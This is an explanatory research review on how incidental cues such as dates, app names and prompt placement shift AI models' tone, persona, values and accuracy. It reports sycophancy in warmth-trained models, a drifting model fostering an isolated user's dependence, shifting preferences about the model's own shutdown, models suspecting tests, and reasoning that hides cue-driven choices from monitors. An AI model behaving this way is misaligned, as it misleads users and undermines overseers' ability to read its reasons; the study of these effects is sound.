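The best-known test of whether the date affects replies began with user complaints in late 2023 that ChatGPT was giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI said the change wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December.

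Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the month stated in a system prompt changes the length of GPT-4 Turbo's replies (reported in Willison, 2023). Lynch gave the model the same programming task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December, and collected 477 replies for each. Replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the random variation in the data, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tests.

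The difference was 212 characters, or 4.9% of the May average. Assuming that the test was two-sided, so that it would have counted a difference in either direction, this p-value corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.2. The size of the effect in standard deviations is then

d = t × √(2/n) = 5.2 × √(2/477) ≈ 0.34

This implies that the lengths of individual replies had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. The effect was small compared with that variation, so a user comparing one reply from each month would often have found the December one longer.

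Ian Arawjo, a researcher then at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow a bell curve. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that he used a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. His objection does not necessarily invalidate a t-test, which mainly requires the averages to behave as if they came from a bell curve. With 477 replies in each group, they usually do, unless a few replies are extraordinarily long.

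Arawjo's failure to reproduce the result is a more serious problem. Van der Watt's article doesn't give Arawjo's sample size, and a replication with fewer than about 136 replies per group would have less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34. Arawjo could therefore have missed a real effect, but the original test compared only two months on one task, so there was little reason to believe in a winter slump without a successful replication. Even if the result had held up, it would have shown a change in length, not in warmth or formality.

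### Later tests of the date

Newer experiments confirm that dates change replies but don't support the idea of a seasonal mood. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the text that six open models receive before a user's message. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the same prompt always gave the same reply and any difference came from the date.

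With two different dates from 2024 to 2026, the final answers differed in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Length changed by an average of 5% to 27%, but this figure counts both increases and decreases, so it is not comparable with Lynch's 4.9%, which is a difference between two averages. Test scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because newly correct answers largely cancelled out newly wrong ones. Moving the date by one day changed whether the answer was correct in 4.3% of cases, about the same effect as changing how many prompts the computer processed together.

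In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates. But there was no general trend over the year, and a date that was good for one model was no more likely than chance to be good for another. For the Llama model they examined most closely, changing the date affected accuracy about as much as rewording the system prompt. GPT-5.1's accuracy differed by up to 4% over one week.

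The models showed no shared pattern across months. If they had learned from people to work less in winter, several should have done worse in the same months. The date therefore seems to act mostly as noise, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, not conversation. Individual models can still react unusually to particular dates. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed the output of one small Llama model five times as much as its median date did.

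Dates from the distant past or future had much larger effects on two Llama models. The researchers searched every year from 0 to 9999 for dates that changed the output most, and one of these lowered a model's accuracy by 36.5 points. The losses came mostly from refusals to answer. If a developer set the date in a history app to 1941 to get a period voice, the model might refuse to answer instead.

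No one appears to have tested whether an assistant becomes more festive when the date is 25 December. It may well, but existing experiments show only that changing the date changes the wording of replies.

### A matched-prompt test for the pirate name

A simple comparison of Black Flag Budget with Clearbook would have the same problem. Using several plain names and several pirate names helps separate the theme from other differences, but a sound test also needs strange names unrelated to pirates.

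| Group | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain names | Clearbook, Tidy Ledger | Show the usual tone |
| Pirate names | Black Flag Budget, Crossbones Cash | Test the theme |
| Odd names | Left Sock Budget, Nine Door Money | Test the effect of any unusual name |
| Plain names with "Talk like a pirate" | Clearbook | Check that raters can detect a pirate voice |

If the pirate names and the odd names both make replies more playful, the model is probably responding to an unusual brand. If only the pirate names do, the theme itself matters. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes a similar precaution in a study of role labels, which used a control group of paraphrases of "helpful assistant" to measure how much replies vary with wording alone.

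The names should have similar lengths and capitalisation across groups, and the date and model version should stay fixed. The researchers should collect replies from all the groups in a mixed order, because a company might update its servers halfway through. Each group should receive the same questions, since some topics can move a model away from its default persona on their own. The questions need a neutral style, or the model may match the user instead of the theme. They should range from a question about an overdraft fee to a request for a short story about saving, where the theme could more easily affect the reply.

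People would then rate the replies without knowing which group each came from, with every app name replaced by "the app" to hide the most obvious clue. They should score formality, warmth and humour separately from mentions of ships or treasure. A language model could do most of the rating if its scores matched people's on a sample, but the app names should be hidden from it too, since they might affect its scores.

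The number of replies depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of replies in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,568 replies per group. With the variation in Lynch's test, an effect of that size would be a difference of about 63 characters, far too small for a user to notice.

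Larger effects can be detected with much less data. In the earlier invented example, the name raised the rate of pirate talk from 2.5% to 12%, and a test could detect that change with about 110 replies per group. If the playful speaker started at 0.5% instead of 5%, the rate would rise only from 0.25% to about 1.5%, and the test would need roughly 900 replies per group.

These figures assume that every reply is independent, but replies under the same name are likely to resemble one another slightly. If r is the correlation between them and m is the number of replies per name, N replies are worth only about

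N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 1,600 replies from 10 pirate names and a correlation of just 0.01, the effective number is about 620. Spreading the same 1,600 replies over 40 names raises it to about 1,150, so it is better to add names than to collect more replies for each. Repeated questions cause the same problem, which is a reason to use many of them.

Before collecting replies, the researchers should choose one main measure, such as rated playfulness, because with twenty measures, one would probably appear significant by chance. They should also test several models, because in the experiments on field descriptions, the same kind of cue affected some models strongly and others hardly at all. A second team should then repeat the test with new replies and new names.

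Such a test would still miss any effect the name has on users, because every group receives the same prepared questions. To measure that effect too, the researchers could show people either Clearbook or Black Flag Budget and let them write their own messages, while giving the model a prompt that contains neither name.

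## Whether the change stops at tone

A matched-prompt test could show that a pirate name makes replies more playful, but not whether it also changes the assistant's persona or values. Researchers have looked for these deeper changes in models' internal activity, statements about themselves, choices and factual errors. Most of this work varied the topic or task of a conversation, and none varied only an app's theme.

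### Distance from the default assistant

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces activations, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction in this space that separates the default assistant from the other characters a model can play. They followed the same steps with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

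1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, and five system prompts for each role.
2. They prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is speaking, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded the replies that didn't play it.
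4. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the remaining replies.
5. They also averaged 1,200 replies from the default assistant, which answered the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

The axis is then a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average for the default assistant − average for the fully played roles

The researchers placed a new reply on the axis by projecting its average activations onto this direction. A high value means the activations resemble the default assistant's.

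The axis measures how far a reply is from the default but not which character has replaced the default. Suppose there are only two dimensions, the default averages (4, 1) and the roles average (1, 1), so the axis is (3, 0). Replies at (2, 5) and (2, −5) then have the same position on the axis, though they are far apart. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant. A sea captain who gives sound financial advice and one who hides money from the bank might also have the same position.

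Persona vectors can help test whether the change stops at tone. These are the directions Chen and colleagues found, each for a single trait, along which system prompts can shift a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on one of the main post-training methods, explains that the procedure starts with only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations when the trait is present and when it is absent. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions. A researcher could use persona vectors to measure humour and sycophancy under Clearbook and Black Flag Budget. If humour rose but sycophancy didn't, that would suggest that only the tone had changed.

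Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis affects behaviour, by pushing a model's activations along it while the model wrote. When Qwen was given the prompt "You are a debugger" and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. Moving activations along one axis can therefore change both claimed identity and style, which is a reason to doubt that the two are fully separate.

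The replies without any push are more relevant to ordinary apps. The researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, because models typically took on these jobs while still saying they were AI. If even a model told "You are a lawyer" usually still says it is an AI, a model given a playful name in a budgeting app probably does too, although a pirate is much further from the default than a lawyer.

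### How the topic affects the persona

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its default persona during a conversation without being asked to. Lu and colleagues studied it in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they invented five users and gave each user 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models in that role. The tested model had no system prompt.

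All three tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened whichever model played the user.

In some conversations, Qwen's advice changed along with its tone. One simulated user confided in Qwen and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with the user forever and did not encourage contact with anyone else. The researchers replayed the user's messages while preventing its activations from falling below the assistant's typical level on the axis. This time Qwen gently suggested that the user connect with other people. The replay is good evidence that the drift contributed to the bad advice, though it covers only one conversation.

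An app's theme could therefore affect the assistant's persona indirectly, through the conversations it attracts. Users of a bereavement app will often write about painful things, and their messages might move the model away from its default persona even if the app's name has no effect. Most questions to a budgeting app are practical, but someone who can't pay the rent may write much as the users in the therapy-like conversations did.

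The experiment varied the topic of conversation rather than an application's theme, and its users were simulated, though people checked that the conversations seemed natural. The three models are mid-sized and ran without reasoning, so larger commercial assistants may drift less, or differently.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) found that how often a care assistant departed from its assigned function, boundaries or procedure in sessions with older adults also varied with topic. It did not count departures from persona. About 10% of all replies were departures. In sessions on physical wellness, the rate rose from 3% at the start to 38% a little past the midpoint, while in sessions on social wellness it never exceeded 11%. Assistants therefore do not always stray furthest from their job when the topic is emotional or sociable.

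### How long a theme's influence might last

If a themed greeting moves an assistant towards a playful persona, the effect might build up over later replies or disappear when the user asks something practical. Lu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into numerical summaries of their meaning, then used these to predict the model's next reply. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.

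The latest message predicted the reply's position on the axis well, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77. It barely predicted the change from the previous reply, with an R² of about 0.10. Two simple models of drift help to show what this means:

- **Reset:** position = effect of the latest message + noise
- **Accumulation:** position = previous position + effect of the latest message + noise

If drift accumulated, the latest message should predict the change well and the position less well. It predicted the position better than the change, which favours the reset model.

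Even under the reset model, the latest message can't fully predict the change, because the change also depends on the message before it. Let R be the R² for position and ρ the correlation between the effects of successive messages. If the noise in each reply is independent, the expected R² for the change is

(1 − ρ)² × R / (2 × (1 − ρR))

If R is 0.65 and ρ is 0.5, an invented but reasonable value for messages on one topic, the result is 0.12. The low figure is therefore about what one would expect if the model's position depended mostly on the latest message.

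A theme in the system prompt differs from a past message because it stays in the input for every reply. The simplest extension of the reset model is

position = effect of the latest message + effect of the theme + noise

In that case, the theme's influence would stay constant, but a strong message could outweigh it. A practical question about an overdraft fee would pull Black Flag Budget's assistant towards its default. A request for a story about saving might let the theme show, since requests for a particular authorial voice were among those that caused drift. The theme could seem to vanish and return within one conversation.

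The experiment can't show how large the theme's effect is, because the tested models had no system prompt. The latest message also partly reflects earlier ones. A user who receives an "ahoy" may reply in pirate talk, which could keep the assistant in the pirate voice. A test could check this by having the user reply playfully in some conversations and plainly in others.

### Stated preferences after long coding sessions

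Coding kept models near their default in Lu and colleagues' conversations, but real programming sessions can affect how a model talks about itself. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long sessions between programmers or writers and AI agents. They put part of a session into a model's input, told the model to set the work aside, and asked a short question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure. A judge model scored how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and the researchers calculated

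drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

A model might say that it has no preferences after filler but choose Python after a real session. With one long session and five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 points between the two conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's was close to zero. In a later extension with newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

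In the larger test with all 57 sessions, answers to questions about identity stayed near the top of the scale after both kinds of text. The models still presented themselves as AI assistants, but their manner changed and they stated preferences more readily. Whether this is a change of persona depends on the definition. The answer "Python" is scored as a complete departure from the assistant, but a programmer might see it as an ordinary answer to a friendly question, and it is a much smaller change than claiming thirty years at sea.

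The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 points, but among five judge models, the average gap was positive with some and negative with others. Their results were more consistent on which models shifted most. Counts of features such as hedging phrases, which need no judge, also showed a shift in the one long session.

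Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly, which is further evidence that it doesn't build up steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect to the session itself. Realistic work on any subject seems able to make a model less guarded. An experimenter who compares a themed app full of account data with an empty prompt could therefore mistake this general effect for an effect of the theme, so the unthemed version needs equally realistic data.

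These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. A shift could go unnoticed as long as the user keeps to the task. A simpler explanation for models from other companies is that they may have copied Claude's manner, since the long session was a transcript of Claude at work.

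### Values in ordinary use

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied values in real conversations with Claude. They started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that depended more on judgment than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that seems to guide a reply, such as "clarity" or "healthy boundaries".

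The researchers found 3,307 values, but a few were far more common than the rest. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. The researchers measured how stable each value was across tasks by dividing the standard deviation of its frequency by its average frequency. Transparency had the lowest ratio, at 1.23, followed by helpfulness at 1.30. Even these two values varied widely, since a ratio above 1 means the standard deviation was larger than the average.

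Other values were closely tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. "Historical accuracy" was associated with controversial historical events, with a score of 24.55. The score is roughly how many standard errors a value's count is above the count expected by chance, and scores above 4.33 were significant.

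This is weak evidence that Claude's values change with the setting. Historical accuracy is unlikely to come up when someone asks how to talk to a sister-in-law, and its absence doesn't mean Claude has stopped valuing it. A person with stable values would also mention different ones at a funeral and at a tax office. Helpfulness and transparency stay constant across settings, which fits the idea of one character adapting to many situations.

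Claude also sometimes mirrored the user's values. Both expressed the same value in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. Huang and colleagues note that this mirroring could be appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Their data can't separate the effects of the setting from those of the people who choose it, and 91% of the original conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old.

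### The same choice in different settings

Trhlik and colleagues avoided the problem of changing topics by asking identical questions in every setting. After the country comparison, they ran a second experiment with the same five models and five settings (four writing tasks and no task). The models chose between outcomes such as saving a life, receiving money or stopping their own shutdown, presented in pairs from a list of 50.

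The broad order of preferences hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The least stable groups of outcomes included human lives and the model's own preservation. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing for a video blog and for none in the other settings.

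The researchers also converted the choices into scores and calculated how much of one outcome was equal in value to another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This overstates the usual difference because it compares the extremes of five noisy estimates. On average, two settings differed by a factor of 1.55.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' values changed or the models chose what suited the piece of writing. A speechwriter can argue a client's case without believing it, and the video blog script in particular required the model to speak as the user. The distinction matters little to a user if the assistant acts on the choice. But an assistant that gives a pirate's financial advice has changed its values in a way that one writing a pirate's opinions into a story has not.

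A smaller experiment suggests that a setting can affect choices with little visible effect on a text's mood. Nine models wrote freely on 100 topics in the same five settings, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The setting affected which models scored highest on each trait, but the differences were tiny (a median of 0.3 percentage points). Raters who look only for a change of voice could therefore miss a change in what the assistant recommends. A test of Black Flag Budget should rate tone but also include some choices, such as whether to repay a debt or keep an emergency fund.

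The version without a writing task was not neutral either, since it produced formal, essay-like reasoning with more hedging than any other setting. A plain app name like Clearbook is also one setting among others, so a difference between Clearbook and Black Flag Budget doesn't show which is closer to the model's "real" preferences.

### Warmth and accuracy

A change meant only to affect tone can also make an assistant less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

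On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, a warm model agreed with a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, while the original model politely disagreed.

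Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points.

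One possible reason is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation. People soften bad news and avoid contradicting a friend who is upset, so warm phrases and easy agreement tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. Training a model on warm phrases could therefore also make it agree more readily. This resembles the persona selection model's claim that traits arrive together, though Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training.

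These results come from training, which changes the model permanently, whereas an app's theme does not. In the closest comparison, three of the original models received a system prompt telling them to be warm. They made similar errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. The largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for a Qwen model and 12 for a Llama model, both when users stated false beliefs. This prompt was still an explicit instruction, and no one appears to have measured accuracy when a model becomes warmer only because of an app's theme.

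In a budgeting app with a cosy name, a worried customer might write that they feel terrible and that surely the bank can't charge the fee twice. A warm reply that wrongly reassures them could cost them another £15. A matched-prompt test could check for this by including questions with known answers, some from users who are upset and mistaken. If accuracy fell only under the cosy name, the theme would have affected the content of the answers as well as their tone.

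### Character in tests before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's testing, includes character traits in an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In automated interviews, the model's ratings of its feelings about its own circumstances were among the most consistent of any model the company had evaluated. This is evidence of a stable self-description, but the interviews covered the model's situation, not its behaviour in different apps.

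The same card reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the Claude app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. Because those instructions were explicit, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of incidental cues. An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, is more relevant. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though the test covered a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

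A model's answers about its own character may also misrepresent how it acts. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, tested AI companions with assigned personas in 2,008 simulated conversations. The companions' answers to a 102-item questionnaire disagreed with turn-by-turn judgments of their behaviour. A personality test given under plain and themed app names could therefore miss a change that appears in conversation, or find one that doesn't.

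Newer models are also harder to test because they may suspect that they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A made-up budgeting app with a name like Left Sock Budget, three lines of account data and a question about the assistant's childhood could easily look like a test. Researchers could reduce the problem by using the system prompts of working apps and changing only the app's name.

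## How uninstructed shifts differ from explicit instructions

A developer who writes "Talk like a pirate" knows why the assistant talks that way and can delete the instruction if customers dislike it. The developer of Black Flag Budget may get a weaker pirate voice without realising that the app's name caused it. No published study compares the effect of an app's name with that of an explicit instruction, so the evidence comes from experiments on writing style, facts about users and assigned personas.

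| | Explicit instruction | Incidental cue |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Large, sometimes to the point of caricature | Usually smaller |
| Conflict | Model makers intend it to win | Has no authority, but sometimes wins |
| Persistence | Fades in long conversations | Unmeasured for app themes |
| Reporting | Models mention it more often | Models mention it less often |
| Reversal | Delete or rewrite the sentence | Find the cue first |

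### Strength and placement

Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested three increasingly explicit prompts on the same texts. They gave four models the first 25 words of each text, taken from Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status. In the first prompt, they asked only for a completion. In the second, they told the model to keep the same style, tone and diction, and in the third, they also named the writer's socioeconomic status. They then compared the completions with the original texts on 94 measures of style.

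Without a label naming the group, the models adapted only slightly to the two groups. On Reddit, for example, people in the higher-status communities used longer words, but the models' words were about equally long for both groups. When the researchers named the group, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the lower-status writers and longer words than the higher-status writers. Pronouns, verbs and adverbs shifted in the right direction without the label and further with it. Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as the human authors in all three versions, with or without explicit instructions.

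A request to complete a text already implies that the style should stay the same, so an app's name would probably have even less effect than those 25 words did. The overshooting also suggests that an instruction like "Talk like a pirate", which names a stereotype, is likely to produce a caricature, while a pirate-themed name might add only an occasional nautical phrase.

A detail's position may matter as well as its wording. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked for descriptions of all the groups and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's group. In five of the six models, it varied more when the user's group appeared in the system prompt, and the difference was largest for Claude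 3.5 Sonnet.

But the two versions differed in more than position, because the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. The results may therefore reflect the added instruction more than the placement. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to rank patients for an organ transplant. It answered in a stereotyped dialect when the system prompt identified the user as Black, but in formal English when the user's message gave the same fact. Neither version mentioned dialect, but the extra instruction could easily have prompted it.

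Some models, especially the smaller ones, also replied as if the user's traits were their own. After being told that the user had a chronic condition, one began its reply "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". Similarly, an assistant in a children's app could start to talk like a child if the system prompt describes the user as one.

Neumann and colleagues also tried hinting at the user's identity through likes, habits and values. When models described other groups, the hints had less effect than a direct statement of identity. In a second task, where models ranked cases for scarce resources, the hints changed most models' rankings more than the direct statement did. So an indirect cue isn't always weaker, though a sentence full of hobbies and values also gives a model more irrelevant words to react to.

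Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a cleaner test of where preference cues are placed. They asked 15 open models for opinions, for example on whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's leanings without asking the models to tailor their answers. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool.

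The answers matched the user's preference 58% of the time when a summary appeared in the user's message, and 43% of the time when raw material came from a tool. The other two combinations fell in between. Each preference had only two options, so some answers would have matched by chance, and the cues had less influence than these rates suggest. The result is still some reason to expect that a themed field name would have less effect in data returned by a tool than in a user's message.

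### When a cue conflicts with an instruction

Under the authority levels in OpenAI's Model Spec, an explicit instruction about tone outranks whatever the setting implies. A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 tested what models do when the two conflict. Its author wrote system prompts that described the user wrongly, for example as a young child, and had another model play the user, whose messages suggested the description was wrong. A simulated adult might mention switching pension providers, but was not supposed to correct the description or ask for a different manner.

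The author ran 16 scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. The same 16 were planned for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only seven finished before the author's budget of tokens ran out. The replies fell into four patterns:

1. **The model shows no sign of noticing the mismatch and keeps following the system prompt.** Llama did this with a user whom the prompt described as a novice cook.
2. **The model notices the evidence but doesn't change its view of the user.** DeepSeek remarked in its reasoning that a supposed beginner in English had written a fairly complex message, and went on treating the person as a beginner.
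3. **The model recognises the mismatch and keeps its manner anyway.** As a "warm and friendly helper for young children", DeepSeek recognised that it was talking to an adult with money worries. It still decided to explain investments and a fall in income during maternity leave in a child's terms.
4. **The model recognises the mismatch and adapts.** DeepSeek did this mainly when the user's expertise differed from the description, as with a supposed cardiologist. It did not do so for age or command of English.

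The study is too weak to show how common each pattern is. The author ran each scenario only once per set-up. The models that wrote the scenarios and played the users repeatedly added explicit requests, and the judge models sometimes counted answers to those requests as adaptation. Llama's average score fell from 5 to 4.25, on a scale that went up to 9, when the author added the instruction "Adapt to the user's needs and level". This drop is more likely a fault in the scoring than a real effect. The evidence for the last three patterns also depends on DeepSeek's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its replies.

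One clear example is enough to show that the third pattern exists, though. It suggests a risk specific to explicit instructions. An assistant told to talk like a pirate might keep doing so with a customer who can't pay the rent, even after recognising that the customer is upset. If the assistant had picked up the pirate talk only from the app's name, it could drop it without disobeying an instruction.

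Explicit instructions don't always override other cues. In Lin's experiment with swapped definitions, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly followed an output field's description over the system prompt. That description stated what each label meant, so it was a much stronger cue than a nautical name would be. No one appears to have tested a themed app whose system prompt asks for a plain tone.

### How long the effect lasts

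Early chat models quickly lost an instructed persona. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, the researchers replaced one message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the prompt. Over 200 conversations, the models followed their prompts noticeably less well within eight rounds. They also began to take on the other speaker's persona.

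The researchers' proposed cause is attention decay. To choose each new word, the network gives every earlier word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

π = sum of the weights on the system prompt's words

If all words had equal weight, a 200-word prompt's share of the total would fall steadily as the conversation grew, from 20% at 1,000 words to 5% at 4,000. Real networks don't weight words equally, and the measured decline was less smooth. In the part of a smaller Llama 2 model that Li and colleagues plotted, the prompt's share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

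Li and colleagues explain the drops with a simplified mathematical model. In it, the assistant's words stay within a narrow range of internal directions set by the system prompt. The other speaker's words come from outside that range and widen it, so later replies can stray further from the prompt. Li and colleagues call the causal link a hypothesis because they had observed only that attention and persona decline together. As a partial test, they increased attention to the system prompt, which balanced persona stability and performance better than two other remedies did.

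Attention decay is only one proposed explanation for persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites Patel and colleagues (2026), who argue that these networks have no way to focus harder on an instruction as competing text builds up. It adds that a trained tendency to please the user may make the problem worse.

Newer models still lose their personas, but more slowly. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested them over more than 100 rounds. Replies gradually became more like those of the same model with no persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. The personas faded less in larger models, but still measurably in the largest.

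The characters lasted longer in interviews about themselves than in conversations about practical tasks, such as recipes and travel plans. Conversations in a budgeting app are closer to the second kind, so even if a developer explicitly asks for a sea captain persona, it may mostly disappear during a long discussion of direct debits.

A persona can also disappear all at once, for a reason unrelated to attention. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated an agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software was sending Paul's description only with the first turn. In a controlled version, none of the 20 sessions that received the description on every turn failed, while 37 of the 40 that received it only once did. Increasing the number of automated check-ins before the test from 1 to 15 did not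 make failure more likely, which is evidence against the persona fading gradually.

The earlier conversation could sometimes replace the missing description. After a person had chatted with the agent in detail about Paul, the agent kept his identity in all 20 sessions, even without the description. These were short sessions with one model, so they don't contradict the fading that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured over 100 rounds.

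No one has measured whether themed cues last longer in a conversation than explicit instructions. A themed name in the system prompt would presumably fade in the same way as an instruction beside it. Both should weaken if attention to the prompt declines, and both disappear if the software drops the prompt, although earlier replies full of "ahoy" remain. Themed field names could last longer because a name like `doubloon_balance` appears again near the end of the input every time the assistant looks up an account, while the developer's instruction stays at the beginning.

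There is some evidence that an uninstructed shift can persist after a coding tool compresses a long session into a summary, as these tools often do to save space. Ding and colleagues examined 169 such compressions and found that the models' shift away from their default manner changed by an average of only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Whether the model reports the cause

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer who reads this reasoning to learn why a model became playful will often find a mention of an explicit instruction, but is less likely to find a mention of an incidental cue, such as the app's pirate name.

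Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. In all 15 models, it did so more often for a plain summary than for raw material, and more often for text in the user's message than for the same text from a tool. The size of the second difference varied enormously, from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in a model from the OLMo family. The share of answers that follow a cue silently is then

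silent following = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that report it)

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, this was about 25% when the evidence was raw material from a tool.

Raw material is harder to read, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Most of the models could identify the preference when asked directly, and after adjustment for clarity, they still reported plain summaries 13 to 14 percentage points more often than raw material. A better objection is that some answers match the user's view by chance. Those answers have no tailoring to report, and they make up a larger share of matches when a cue is weak. Part of the gap may therefore reflect weaker influence rather than poorer reporting.

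A cue's influence can be harder to detect when the model wasn't told to act on it. Gema and colleagues also describe an experiment by Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which the prompt told a model to act on a cue and hide that it had done so. A second model that read its reasoning caught 60% to 94% of the resulting changes. When the prompt only mentioned the same cue in passing, the detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of four settings.

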